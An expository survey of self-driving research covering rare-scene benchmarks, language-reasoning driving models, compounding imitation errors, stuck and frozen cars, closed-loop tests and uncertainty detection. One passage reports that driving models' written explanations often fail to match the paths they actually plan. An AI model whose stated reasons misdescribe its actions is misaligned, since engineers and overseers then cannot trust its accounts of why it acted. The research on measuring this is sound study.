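A generated scene also doesn't include the correct response for the car. The model may have been trained on enough video to generate a convincing police officer, but someone must still decide what the car should do when the officer points at it, and the simulated officer must react as a real one would. Engineers must also think of a situation, or find a video of it, before they can generate it. If they thought of 5,000 of the 100,000 kinds of surprise and trained the cars to handle them all, their fleet would still meet 38 surprises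 a week, down from 40. As with real data, generated scenes help much more if a car that has practised with an elephant also learns how to treat other large animals.

### A test made of rare scenes

A test drawn from ordinary driving would reveal little about how a system handles rare situations, so Waymo released a public dataset of unusual scenes. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe how they chose 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each. They searched Waymo's driving logs with hand-written rules for categories such as construction, cyclists, debris and special vehicles, and used the Gemini language model to look for particular unusual objects. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of logs, the search picked out 6,888 miles. People then reviewed the results and kept about 30%, or 0.03% of the original distance.

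That is about one mile in every 3,000, so many of these scenes are far more common than the surprises in Koopman's argument. An experienced driver will have met most of the categories. The search also depends on what the engineers thought to look for, and the dataset can't include situations that never occurred in Waymo's logs.

For each clip, human raters picked the moment when the unusual event first became visible. An existing prediction model proposed up to 64 paths for the next five seconds. Software narrowed these to about a dozen, and the raters chose three to score. Each path started with 10 points and lost two for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. At least one of the three paths had to be good.

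A system under test sees the camera images, the car's recent movement and a simple instruction to go left, right or straight on, and then plans its own path. If this path stays close enough to one of the rated paths, it gets that path's score. At 11 metres a second or faster, "close enough" means within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways after three seconds, and within 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. Outside these limits the score is

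*s* × 0.1^(*r* − 1),

where *s* is the raters' score and *r* is the larger of the two distances divided by its limit. Suppose the best rated path has 9 points and the system's path is 1.2 metres to one side of it after three seconds. Then *r* is 1.2 and the score is 9 × 0.1^0.2, or 5.7. If the path is back within the limits after five seconds, it scores 9 there, and the average is 7.3. No plan gets less than 4, even if it turns the wrong way.

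In *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, Seo and Joa (2026) report a score of 8.135 on the hidden test scenes, which they describe as the best published result. The previous best, from *DriveMA* (2026), was 8.079, and the winner of Waymo's 2025 challenge scored 7.986. Overall scores have therefore improved slowly, and scores on the hardest scenes remain lower. *DriveMA* reports that the smaller of its two models scored 8.060 overall but 7.251 on "Spotlight", a set of especially challenging scenes.

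An average of 8 is worse than it sounds. A system that scored 9.1 on four-fifths of the scenes and got the other fifth completely wrong would average 8.08, because each failure still scores the minimum of 4. A rated path with one safety problem and no other fault would also score 8. These scores also do not describe Waymo's taxis, which use lidar and radar as well as cameras and have learned from far more data.

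The test is also open-loop, so small errors cannot build up as they do on the road. Xu and colleagues chose this design because realistic sensor simulation required too many resources. A five-second path is too short to show whether a car gets past a closed road or waits in front of it for an hour.

### Models that reason in language

Several companies hope that language models can supply the general knowledge that people bring to their first driving lesson. Waymo's EMMA, an early example, used Gemini to plan, detect objects and interpret road layouts, all expressed as text tasks.

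NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in images, writes text and outputs movements. The model first writes a short explanation that links something in the scene to a driving decision. A second part of the network then uses the explanation and the images to produce a path for the next 6.4 seconds. NVIDIA trained the model on explanations tied to specific decisions, because earlier datasets were full of vague advice such as "be cautious". The company then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, to improve the explanations and make the paths match them.

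NVIDIA reports that a model trained to explain its decisions planned up to 12% more accurately in challenging cases than a similar model that only output paths. In closed-loop simulation, the car left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. The process took 99 milliseconds, fast enough for use on the road. These are the developer's own results, but they suggest that this kind of training can improve driving.

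It is less clear that the model drives better because it follows its explanations. Seo and Joa tested this on Alpamayo 1.5, a later model with 10 billion parameters. The model builds its path in several small steps, and at each step they calculated the update both with the written explanation (*v*₁) and without it (*v*₀). They used *v*₀ + *w*(*v*₁ − *v*₀) as the update. Setting *w* = 0 leaves out the explanation, and *w* = 1 gives the normal model.

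The normal model passed 252 of 300 closed-loop scenes in a simulator built from real drives. It passed 243 with the explanation removed and 254 with the explanation at half strength. Seo and Joa ran each scene only once per setting, so chance could explain these differences. Their best result, 262, came from a small controller that chose a new value of *w* at every step. In a separate open-loop test, removing the explanation brought the planned paths slightly closer to the human driver's. On Waymo's rare scenes, however, the model scored 8.24 normally and 8.14 with the explanation at quarter strength, so the explanation seems to help somewhat there.

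The explanations a driving model writes are often wrong, and its path may not follow them. Seo and Joa cite a finding that fewer than half of one model's explanations matched the scene. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes experiments on four models in which researchers edited the explanations and removed objects from the images. In two of the models, the presence or wording of an explanation affected the path more than its meaning did. The Alpamayo models responded more to the meaning, but when their explanations described a move to the left or right, the path did not reliably go that way. Engineers therefore can't rely on these explanations to learn why a car did something.

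The explanations also leave out some of the actions that rare situations call for. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) collected examples from Alpamayo 1.5 and found that the model rarely or never wrote about pulling over, abandoning a sideways move or edging out of its lane to get round something, as a car behind a parked delivery van needs to do.

Models that use language also have no clear lead on Waymo's test. DriveMA's smaller model, which uses language, scored 8.060, while RAP, the best planner without language in the same comparison, scored 8.043. RAP also came close on the Spotlight scenes, with 7.204 against 7.251. If general knowledge from text were already solving the problem of rare situations, the gap on these scenes should be larger.

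### New cities, countries and weather

A company that expands to a new city can expect a distribution shift. Lane markings, signals and road layouts change, and so do unwritten local customs. Koopman lists several such customs from his own experience, including residents reserving street parking spaces with chairs and the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turns left ahead of oncoming traffic as the light turns green.

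Waymo's test scenes include cities that do not appear in the training scenes, so they partly test whether what a system has learned carries over to new places. But the main score is an average over types of situation, not over cities, so a system could do well in familiar cities and badly in new ones without the score showing it. A clearer test would keep the vehicle and type of situation the same and report results for familiar and unfamiliar cities separately.

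Xu and colleagues suggest that models that reason in language make better use of driving data from other sources, because they can learn abstract knowledge that still applies when the images look different. Their comparison only weakly supports this. AutoVLA, which used two extra datasets, scored 7.556, while HMVLM, a similar model trained only on Waymo's scenes, scored 7.736. The two models also differed in prompts and training methods, so the effect of the extra data is hard to isolate.

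Transfer to a different vehicle looks more promising. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 1.5 for cameras and a car unlike Waymo's. Seo and Joa wrote fixed rules to convert Waymo's images into the form the model expected and to adapt the model's paths to Waymo's car. They got the 8.24 without retraining the model. This shows that a model's planning can transfer to new equipment in an open-loop test, but not that the model would drive safely in a new country.

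Weather affects both how a car moves and what its sensors detect. Waymo can simulate the Golden Gate Bridge in snow, and this may help its perception software recognise lanes and cars in those conditions. Waymo's published examples don't show whether the simulation also models how tyres slip on ice, which the planning software must account for to brake in time.

### Will scale close the gap?

Baniodeh and colleagues found evidence for scaling: larger models trained on more data made steadily fewer driving errors in simulation, with no change in the basic method. They call scale a key way to improve performance in a wide variety of situations. Their models were also small compared with language models. Supporters of scaling can add that developers no longer have to rely on driving data alone, since models such as Genie 3 and Gemini provide knowledge learned from video and text. A network that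 has learned about floods from thousands of videos may not need data from cars driving into one.

Koopman doubts that developers will solve the problem in the foreseeable future. He argues that the world keeps changing and that ordinary things combine in too many ways for anyone to collect every combination. He also doubts that each fix will work, pointing to Waymo's trouble with school buses, and speculates that bad behavior is harder to train out of end-to-end systems. He thinks catching enough edge cases to make the remaining risk acceptable will easily take another decade, if it is possible at all.

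The two sides disagree mainly about generalisation. Baniodeh and colleagues' curves show that scale reduces errors in situations broadly like those in the training data, while Koopman is concerned with situations missing from it. Researchers could test his claim by removing every example of one kind of event, such as people directing traffic, training models of increasing size on the rest, and measuring failures on the removed kind. If those failures fell as quickly as failures on other events, the number of kinds of rare event would matter much less. If they stayed level, more miles would help only with the kinds of event that occurred in those miles.

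Koopman does not think a car must learn every rare situation to be safe. In 2018 he wrote that it would also need a way to detect surprises, so that it could stay safe even when it had not learned how to handle them. Detecting them is hard because machine learning systems tend to be overconfident in precisely the situations they have not learned.

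## How small errors compound, and why a stopped car may stay stopped

A driverless car's own small mistakes can lead it into a situation missing from its training data, even on an ordinary street where nothing rare has happened.

### How a copied policy drifts

Suppose engineers train a network to imitate recordings of drivers who always stayed within 30 centimetres of the centre of their lane. While driving at 30 miles an hour, the network steers slightly too far left, so the car points one degree away from the direction of the lane.

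After one second the car is 23 centimetres left of centre. Few of the recordings show a driver steering back from there, so the network's next outputs are less accurate. After two seconds the car is 47 centimetres off centre, further than any of the drivers went. The network was never trained on images like these, so it may steer back, hold its course or turn further left.

Good teachers make this problem worse because they rarely need to recover from mistakes. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) used a program as the teacher in the CARLA driving simulator. The program kept to the centre of the lane at a steady 35 kilometres an hour on straight roads, so a network that copied it would see almost no examples of a car returning from the edge.

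### The T²ε bound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on how much damage such mistakes can do, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. A policy makes *T* decisions in a row, and each decision costs between 0 and 1. The cost might be 1 whenever the car does something the expert would not have done. In the situations that the expert visited, the policy chooses a different action from the expert with probability *ε*. If *J*(*π*) is the policy's expected total cost and *J*(*π*\*) is the expert's, then

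*J*(*π*) ≤ *J*(*π*\*) + *T*²*ε*.

The chance that the policy makes at least one mistake in *T* decisions is at most *Tε*. After a mistake, the car may be somewhere the expert never went, where *ε* no longer describes the policy's accuracy. In the worst case, every decision then has a cost of 1, for a total of at most *T*. Multiplying the chance of a mistake by its greatest possible cost gives a bound of *T*²*ε*.

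A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 100 in ten seconds. If *ε* is 0.001, it has at most a 10% chance of making a mistake in that time. A mistake could lead to up to 100 wrong decisions, so the expected number of extra wrong decisions is at most 10. If the car recovered immediately from each mistake, that number would be only *Tε*, or 0.1. For a drive of 1,000 decisions, the bound is 1,000, which is uninformative because the car can't make more than 1,000 wrong decisions in that drive.

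The bound describes the worst case, but some tasks come close to it. Ross and colleagues cite a task in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. During training it always sees the correct previous item, but afterwards it sees its own last answer. Their formula for the expected number of mistakes is

*T*/2 − (1 − (1 − 2*ε*)^(*T*+1))/(4*ε*) + 1/2.

With *ε* = 0.001 and *T* = 100, this gives 4.7 mistakes, 47 times as many as there would be if no error led to another. A similar risk arises when a language model continues a text containing its own mistake.

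### When errors compound, and when they don't

Whether errors compound depends largely on how easily the car can recover. Ross and colleagues also prove that the extra cost is at most *uTε*. Here *ε* is the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. An expert can bring a car back from 20 centimetres off centre within a second or two, so *u* is small and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to *T*. If the wrong action takes the car off a bridge, *u* is close to *T* and the extra cost can again grow with *T*².

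*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) divides imitation problems into three regimes, according to what the network can represent and which situations the expert has visited. In the table, *C* is the largest ratio of the learner's visit frequency to the expert's for any one situation. The last column assumes *T* = 100, *ε* = 0.001, *u* = 1 and *C* = 5.

| Regime | Conditions | Most that plain imitation can add to the cost | Example |
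|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | The network can represent the expert's policy exactly | Falls to 0 with enough data | 0 |
| Goldilocks | It can't, but the expert sometimes visits every situation the learner reaches | *TCuε* | 0.5 |
| Hard | It can't, and the learner reaches situations the expert never visited | *T*²*ε* | 10 |

Spencer and colleagues, some of whom worked at the self-driving company Aurora, suspect that the Goldilocks regime is fairly common in practice. In that regime, developers can run the learner in an accurate simulator, then give more weight to recordings of the situations it reaches more often than the expert does. This removes the factor *C* without more help from the expert. The team also found that plain imitation does very well on the benchmarks then in common use, which suggests that those tests were too easy to reveal compounding errors.

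Driving probably includes both difficult regimes. Human drivers constantly drift a little and correct themselves, so a large enough set of recordings will contain small recoveries. A car that has driven halfway into a closed work zone is much closer to the hard regime, because recordings of careful drivers almost never show how to get out.

### DAgger and earlier remedies

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", to collect the missing recoveries. It works as follows:

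1. Record the expert driving and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy drive, and save the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action they would have taken in each of these situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, and train a new policy on everything collected so far.
5. Repeat from step 2, and finally choose the policy that performs best in validation.

In the drift example, the first policy takes the car 47 centimetres off centre. The expert looks at the image from that position and answers "steer right", which gives the next policy an example to follow. In early rounds the expert can also make some driving decisions, because a poor first policy might spend its time in situations that a better one would never reach.

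Ross and colleagues show that if some policy of the chosen type can fit all the collected data well, then after a number of rounds roughly proportional to *T*, at least one of the policies has a low error rate in the situations it reaches itself. Its extra loss then grows as *uTε* instead of *T*²*ε*. In their tests, DAgger beat earlier methods at steering in a kart-racing game and at playing *Super Mario Bros*.

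The main drawback is the amount of the expert's time this takes. Spencer and colleagues point out that people find it hard to give quick, accurate steering commands when the commands have no effect on the car. Letting a half-trained policy drift towards a kerb on a real road would also be dangerous. In a simulator, a program with access to the exact position of everything can act as the expert. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a version that trains many simulated cars together from images. Roboticists use a related idea when they train robots on human corrections.

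Earlier developers created the recoveries artificially. Dean Pomerleau, whom Spencer and colleagues credit with first observing the problem in 1989, built ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a van. To train it, he shifted camera images sideways, as if the van were off centre, and paired them with the steering needed to return. Waymo's ChauffeurNet, from 2018, applied the same idea to whole paths. Its developers moved the car off its recorded path and trained the network to bring it back. These methods take little effort and need no further help from the driver, but they only cover the deviations that engineers think of. Shifting an image sideways can't teach a stopped car when to start moving again.

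### The inertia problem

A car waits at a red light for 30 seconds while its computer records ten examples a second. In the first 299 examples the driver keeps the car still, and in the last one the driver presses the accelerator. A network trained on this recording could ignore the traffic light and learn that a stationary car should remain stationary, and it would be right in 99.7% of the examples.

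On the road, this rule can keep a stopped car from starting again. The network responds to a speed of zero by keeping the car still, even after the light turns green. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. Their networks received a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command, and learned from 2, 10, 50 or 100 hours of simulated driving. The researchers then tested each network on a series of trips and counted a failure as inertia if the car stood still for at least eight seconds before time ran out, with no attempt to accelerate.

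The share of trips that failed this way rose with the amount of training data. In most conditions, the networks trained on 10 hours completed more trips than those trained on 100. Codevilla and colleagues explain that extra hours mostly repeat common behaviour, so the amount of data grows faster than its variety. All the training data came from one small simulated town, and more varied recordings might not have had this effect.

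To weaken the shortcut, the researchers also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the camera image. This encouraged it to use visual cues such as free space and traffic lights. In an unfamiliar town with new weather, the completion rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars still got stuck. Chance in training also mattered a lot. Two networks differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training examples, yet one was more likely to hit other vehicles and the other tended to stop until time ran out.

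### Causal confusion

The inertia problem is a case of causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose camera can see the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so a network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. When the network is driving, the light stays off until the car brakes, and the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian because the light is off.

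To test the idea, the researchers trained identical networks with and without access to the previous action on five simple control tasks and video games. In *Pong*, for example, they displayed the previous action as a small number in the corner of the screen. Both kinds of network predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings not used in training. But when the networks controlled the game, those that could see the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or never did.

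As a remedy, they also proposed training one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then trying different subsets in the task and keeping the one that earns the most reward. On two of the control tasks, this found the correct inputs within tens of attempts. The method needs inputs that separate into distinct items, such as "position of the ball", and the researchers hadn't yet tested it on realistic driving.

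Spencer and colleagues dispute the diagnosis. In these experiments the network could observe everything that influenced the expert, so they argue that no hidden cause was confusing it. With unlimited data covering every situation, and a network flexible enough to copy the expert, plain imitation would learn the right rule. They see the failure as another case of distribution shift. The network relies on a feature that predicts well in recordings, and its own actions then change how that feature behaves.

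Codevilla and colleagues found that more data made inertia worse, but they used 100 hours from one town, so their result doesn't show what data covering every situation would do. The practical advice is similar either way, because recordings of the expert alone are a poor guide to which inputs the policy can trust once it is in control. Researchers are still looking for other sources of this information. *GABRIL* (2025) describes using an eye tracker to record where the human expert looks, so that training can favour what the expert was watching.

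### The freezing robot problem

A car can also freeze when its software hasn't learned a bad habit. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot problem" in robots moving through crowds. When the surroundings become complex enough, the planner finds every path forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) notes that a workable path usually exists.

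*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) lists uncertainty about where pedestrians will be as one cause of freezing. If the error in a planner's forecast of a pedestrian's position grows by half a metre for each second ahead, each person blocks a circle four metres wide after four seconds, and a few such circles can fill a pavement.

But Trautman and Krause argued that better forecasts would not solve the problem. Suppose a robotaxi needs a 12-metre gap to join a queue of slow traffic, and the cars are 8 metres apart. Its software correctly predicts that each driver will keep going at the same speed if the robotaxi stays where it is. Every path into the queue therefore ends in a collision, however long the robotaxi waits. A human driver would edge forward until somebody slowed down to make room. The planner can't find this solution if its forecasts treat the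 other drivers' movements as fixed, because the gap opens only when the robotaxi moves.

The remedy is to jointly predict the movements of the robot and the people around it. Trautman, Ma and colleagues built such a planner in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* and tested whether cooperation improves navigation in 488 runs through dense crowds. But relying on cooperation has a risk, because the driver the planner expects to slow down may be looking at a phone. Edging forward reduces this risk, since the car can still stop if the other driver doesn't respond.

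Inertia and freezing look alike from outside. A planner that has frozen in traffic will move once the traffic clears, but a network with the inertia problem may stay stopped at a green light on an empty road.

### Why open-loop scores mislead

An open-loop test on recorded drives measures *ε*, the error rate in situations that the expert reached. Two policies can both have an *ε* of 0.001, yet over 100 decisions, one that recovers from its mistakes may have an expected extra cost of 0.1, while one that doesn't may have an expected extra cost close to 10. The test can't distinguish them, because a policy's mistakes never change the recording.

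Open-loop scores can even rank policies wrongly. De Haan and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who trained two networks to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The networks were identical except that one also received the car's recent path.

| | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
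| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with more information predicted the expert better but drove about half as far, with more than twice as many interventions. The difference in collisions is less certain because that network's collisions varied widely. Baniodeh and colleagues' scaling results suggest that an open-loop score may still help track progress within one design, but it is a weak basis for choosing between designs.

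Some tests fall between the two. The NAVSIM benchmark takes a single plan from a model and simulates it for four seconds among replayed road users. The simulation can show that the plan leads to a collision, but the model never has to revise its plan after a mistake.

### Reinforcement learning for driving

In reinforcement learning, a policy acts in a simulator, receives rewards or penalties for the results, and changes its behaviour to earn more reward. It therefore trains in the situations its own actions create. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), an early large-scale study by Lu, Fu and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, combined reinforcement learning with imitation, using more than 100,000 miles of human driving recorded in San Francisco.

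Their reward contained only penalties. The collision term was min(*d* − 1, 0), where *d* is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, so the penalty began when the car came within a metre of another vehicle. A similar term penalised leaving the road or getting close to its edge. The full objective was this reward plus a measure of how well the policy matched the human drivers, weighted by *λ*. The policy learned ordinary driving by imitation, and the penalties guided it where recordings were scarce.

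The researchers split the recordings into ten-second scenarios. They used a classifier to rank the scenarios by how likely a Waymo planner was to have a collision or near miss in them. Training on the hardest tenth worked best for every method, with these results:

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenarios | Failures, all scenarios | Distance covered, compared with the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
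| Open-loop imitation | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

A failure meant colliding or leaving the road. In the hardest scenarios, the combined method failed 38% less often than closed-loop imitation and 55% less often than open-loop imitation. Over all scenarios, however, closed-loop imitation failed slightly less often than the combined method.

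The combined method also covered less distance, and its reward helps to explain why. A car that stands still, more than a metre from everything, gets a reward of zero, which is the highest possible. Only the imitation part of the objective encourages it to move. Lu and colleagues found that adding a small reward for progress made the car go much further without seriously harming safety, while a large one made it less safe. Developers who penalise collisions therefore also have to decide how much to reward progress, or they may train a car to get stuck.

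The other road users in these simulations replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react. The researchers examined 40 failures of the combined method, and in 15 of them a replayed road user ran into the car because the car had departed from the recording. A real driver might have braked. Replayed drivers also never make room, so a policy trained among them can't learn that edging forward will open a gap.

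### Self-play

In self-play, copies of the policy being trained replace the recordings. They control all the cars in a simulation, and each tries to reach its destination without crashing. *TerraZero* (2026) explains that as the policy improves, the other cars also drive better, so training gets harder without any work from engineers. The copies also react to one another, so the policy can learn when another driver will give way.

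Apple's 2025 Gigaflow study, the best-known example for driving, trained a single policy for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians without human demonstrations. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) cites the study's main result of more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, defined as collisions or leaving the road. A person driving 20,000 kilometres a year would take more than 150 years to cover that distance.

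This figure can't be compared with a crash rate on real roads. The policy drove among copies of itself, which had all learned the same habits. According to *TerraZero*, the maps were entirely synthetic. *SHRED* (2026) adds that all the road users followed the same equations of motion, so a simulated pedestrian moved by the same rules as a car. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* notes that earlier self-play policies, unlike its own, received a tidy description of the scene instead of camera images. Gigaflow is therefore good evidence that a policy can learn robust driving decisions without a teacher, but little evidence about perception.

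The result may also be hard to repeat. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* reports an attempt to reproduce it with different simulation software, as a step toward driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. The models did not match Gigaflow's performance, but the researchers had made major changes to the training, so this doesn't show that the original result was wrong.

More fundamentally, a policy that trains with copies of itself can settle on customs that people don't share. Suppose the copies learn that, at a narrow gap between parked cars, whichever car is further from the kerb goes first. This works in self-play because every driver follows the rule, but a human driver wouldn't know it. *SPACeR* (2025) describes the divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. Its method rewards the policy for acting as a model trained on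 human driving would. This brings back some dependence on recordings, though the policy still practises among drivers that react to it.

### Closed-loop results in 2026

Bench2Drive, which runs in CARLA, is the most widely used closed-loop test for end-to-end driving models. Its 220 routes each contain one difficult scenario. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains its two main measures. The success rate is the share of routes completed without an infraction, and the driving score combines the distance completed with penalties for infractions. In *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues ran eight published models on all the routes.

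| Model | Driving score | Success rate | Time stationary |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite\* | 96.6 | 91% | 20% |
| TFv6 | 94.5 | 86% | 20% |
| SimLingo | 87.7 | 71% | 32% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 87.2 | 70% | 7% |
| CaRL\* | 81.8 | 57% | 25% |
| Orion | 75.3 | 51% | 23% |
| VAD | 46.2 | 18% | 48% |
| UniAD | 37.6 | 11% | 46% |

\* Has privileged information from the simulator.

TFv6, the best model without privileged information, still failed on 31 of the 220 routes. *CLEAR* (2026) reports that its newer model, after fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, had the highest driving score and success rate in the paper's own comparison. *AgentMoT* (2026) claims that its model, also newer than TFv6, had the best results among models that learned from PDM-Lite's driving.

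The two weakest models, UniAD and VAD, spent almost half their time standing still, yet they had the best scores on Bench2Drive's comfort measure. That measure divides a drive into one-second pieces and counts those without sharp acceleration, braking or turning. A stationary car always passes. Software errors also made nearly all real driving fail the comfort test, so the score mostly measured how long a car had been stopped. The correlation between the two was 0.97. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues corrected the errors and scored comfort by distance instead of time, it fell to 0.06.

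They also found that the test's standard controller sometimes discarded a model's steering and aimed for the next point on the route. In some scenarios it did this in more than half of all frames. This corrected the drift that a closed-loop test should reveal. The researchers switched this feature off for the two models it affected and tested them on a smaller set of ten routes. UniAD failed every route, and its driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8. VAD's score barely changed. A simple program that used no camera input, drove at 5 metres a second and steered towards the route points scored 48.6, a few points below either model's original score.

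Bench2Drive's routes are also short, at roughly 100 to 200 metres, which leaves errors little time to build up. If a car has an 86% chance of passing each difficult scenario, and the chances are independent, it has only a 22% chance of passing ten in a row. *CLEAR* includes results on longest6 v2, a CARLA benchmark with much longer routes. All the earlier imitation-trained models in its comparison failed every route, and reinforcement learning produced large improvements on every measure.

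## How a vehicle recognises trouble and comes to a safe stop

A driverless car can stay safe in a situation it can't handle if its software detects the difficulty in time and the car then stops in a suitable place. Engineers treat detection as a question of probability and consequences.

### When to continue and when to ask

A car that is unsure of its plan can carry on, or it can pause and request help from a person. Carrying on is costly only if the plan is wrong. A pause delays the passenger and the traffic behind every time, but usually only a little. If *p* is the chance that the plan is wrong, *E* the cost of an error and *A* the cost of asking, the car should ask when

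*p* × *E* > *A*, or equivalently *p* > *A*/*E*.

This is a version of Chow's reject rule, which C. K. Chow developed in 1957 and 1970 for programs that sort things into classes. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which declining to answer is a fifth as bad as making a mistake. The program should then answer only when its estimated chance of being right is above 80%. An estimate of 88% leads to the same decision as one of 96%, so the estimates need to be accurate only around the threshold.

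In driving, the threshold is much lower. If an error is 10,000 times as bad as a pause, the car should ask for help whenever the chance of error exceeds 1 in 10,000. At a chance of 1 in 2,000, the expected harm from carrying on equals that of five pauses, so the car should ask. At 1 in 50,000, it equals a fifth of a pause, so the car should drive on.

The rule can fail because the car has to use its own estimate of *p*. Suppose the real chance that a lane is closed is 1 in 20, but the software puts it at 1 in 100,000. It then calculates the expected harm of driving on as a tenth of a pause instead of 500 pauses, so the car never asks. It still wouldn't ask if the threshold were halved. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the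 Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are badly wrong.

The rule therefore depends on calibration, the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. If well-calibrated software gives each of 1,000 scenes a 1% chance of failure, about ten should end in failure. Researchers commonly measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group predictions by confidence, find the gap between predicted and actual failure rates in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

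Calibration is hard to check when the acceptable error rate is 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 30,000 scenes without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate in scenes like these is below that level.

### Ambiguity and novelty

*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two reasons for a classifier to decline to answer, following the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021). In an ambiguous case, the input fits more than one label. For example, a stopped van might be making a delivery or waiting in a queue, even if the training data contains thousands of both. In a novel case, the training data contains little or nothing like the input.

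A network's own probabilities are more useful for detecting ambiguity than novelty. Training on many similar vans, some parked and some queuing, pushes the network towards an intermediate probability that such a van is parked. But training does not determine the output for a scene unlike anything in the data, so the network may still give a probability of 0.99. Developers therefore look for other signals that a scene is unfamiliar.

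### Signals of trouble

One sign of trouble is disagreement between models. Engineers can train several networks from different random starting points and compare their outputs. The networks tend to agree on familiar scenes, where the training data constrains them all, and to disagree on unfamiliar ones. Another method, Monte Carlo dropout, requires training only one network, which is run several times with random parts switched off.

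*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) tests dropout as a measure of uncertainty on about 113,000 simulated drives. A drive failed if the car collided, left the road or did not finish. In the tenth of drives with the lowest uncertainty, 1.01% failed, compared with 14.96% in the tenth with the highest. Failures to finish had the largest relative increase as uncertainty rose, so uncertainty may also help to predict when a car will get stuck. The researchers used 1,000 of the training maps to convert uncertainty into a probability of failure. On 10,000 maps not used in training, the calibration error was 0.014.

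This is a good result for ranking easy and hard drives, but it is far too imprecise for a threshold of 1 in 10,000. An error of 1.4 percentage points is 140 times that threshold. About 1 in 100 of even the least uncertain drives failed, so a car that applied the threshold to whole drives would ask for help on nearly all of them. Testing on new maps is also less demanding than testing on a new kind of event.

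Disagreement can also occur within a single planner that generates many possible paths. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such a planner, which measures uncertainty by the spread of its paths. A simple rule based on this measure raised the planner's driving score in the CARLA simulator by 1.7%.

Another approach detects unfamiliar input by comparing the car's forecasts with what happens next. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats this as a search for a change point, the unknown moment when the car enters an unfamiliar scene and its forecast errors begin to follow a different pattern. The detector must detect the change quickly without raising too many false alarms.

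Suppose the detector raises one false alarm per car every 100 hours. A fleet of 4,000 cars on the road would then produce 40 an hour. Engineers can reduce this number by making the detector wait for more evidence, but a car at 30 miles an hour travels another 27 metres during a two-second wait. The method also detects an unfamiliar scene only if the scene causes forecast errors. A car in a coned-off lane may correctly forecast the movement of every vehicle around it, which is one way a freeway work-zone incursion can remain a silent error.

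The timers and distance checks that reveal a stuck car need no probabilities, but they miss silent errors.

Self-checks look for faults in equipment, for example by comparing the speeds of the four wheels or checking a camera's alignment. They are useful but limited. On the morning of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, signalled that its right front camera needed recalibration, and the company completed the work before noon. That night the same car struck and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Investigators found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The cameras had recorded the woman, but the software had misinterpreted the scene.

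### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a single prediction into a range or set of answers with a chosen error rate. Suppose engineers want a region that contains a cyclist's position two seconds from now at least 90% of the time. They take 1,000 past forecasts, measure how far each was from the cyclist's actual position, and sort the distances from smallest to largest. If the 901st distance is 1.5 metres, they draw a circle of that radius around each new forecast. The car can slow down or ask for help if the circle overlaps its path.

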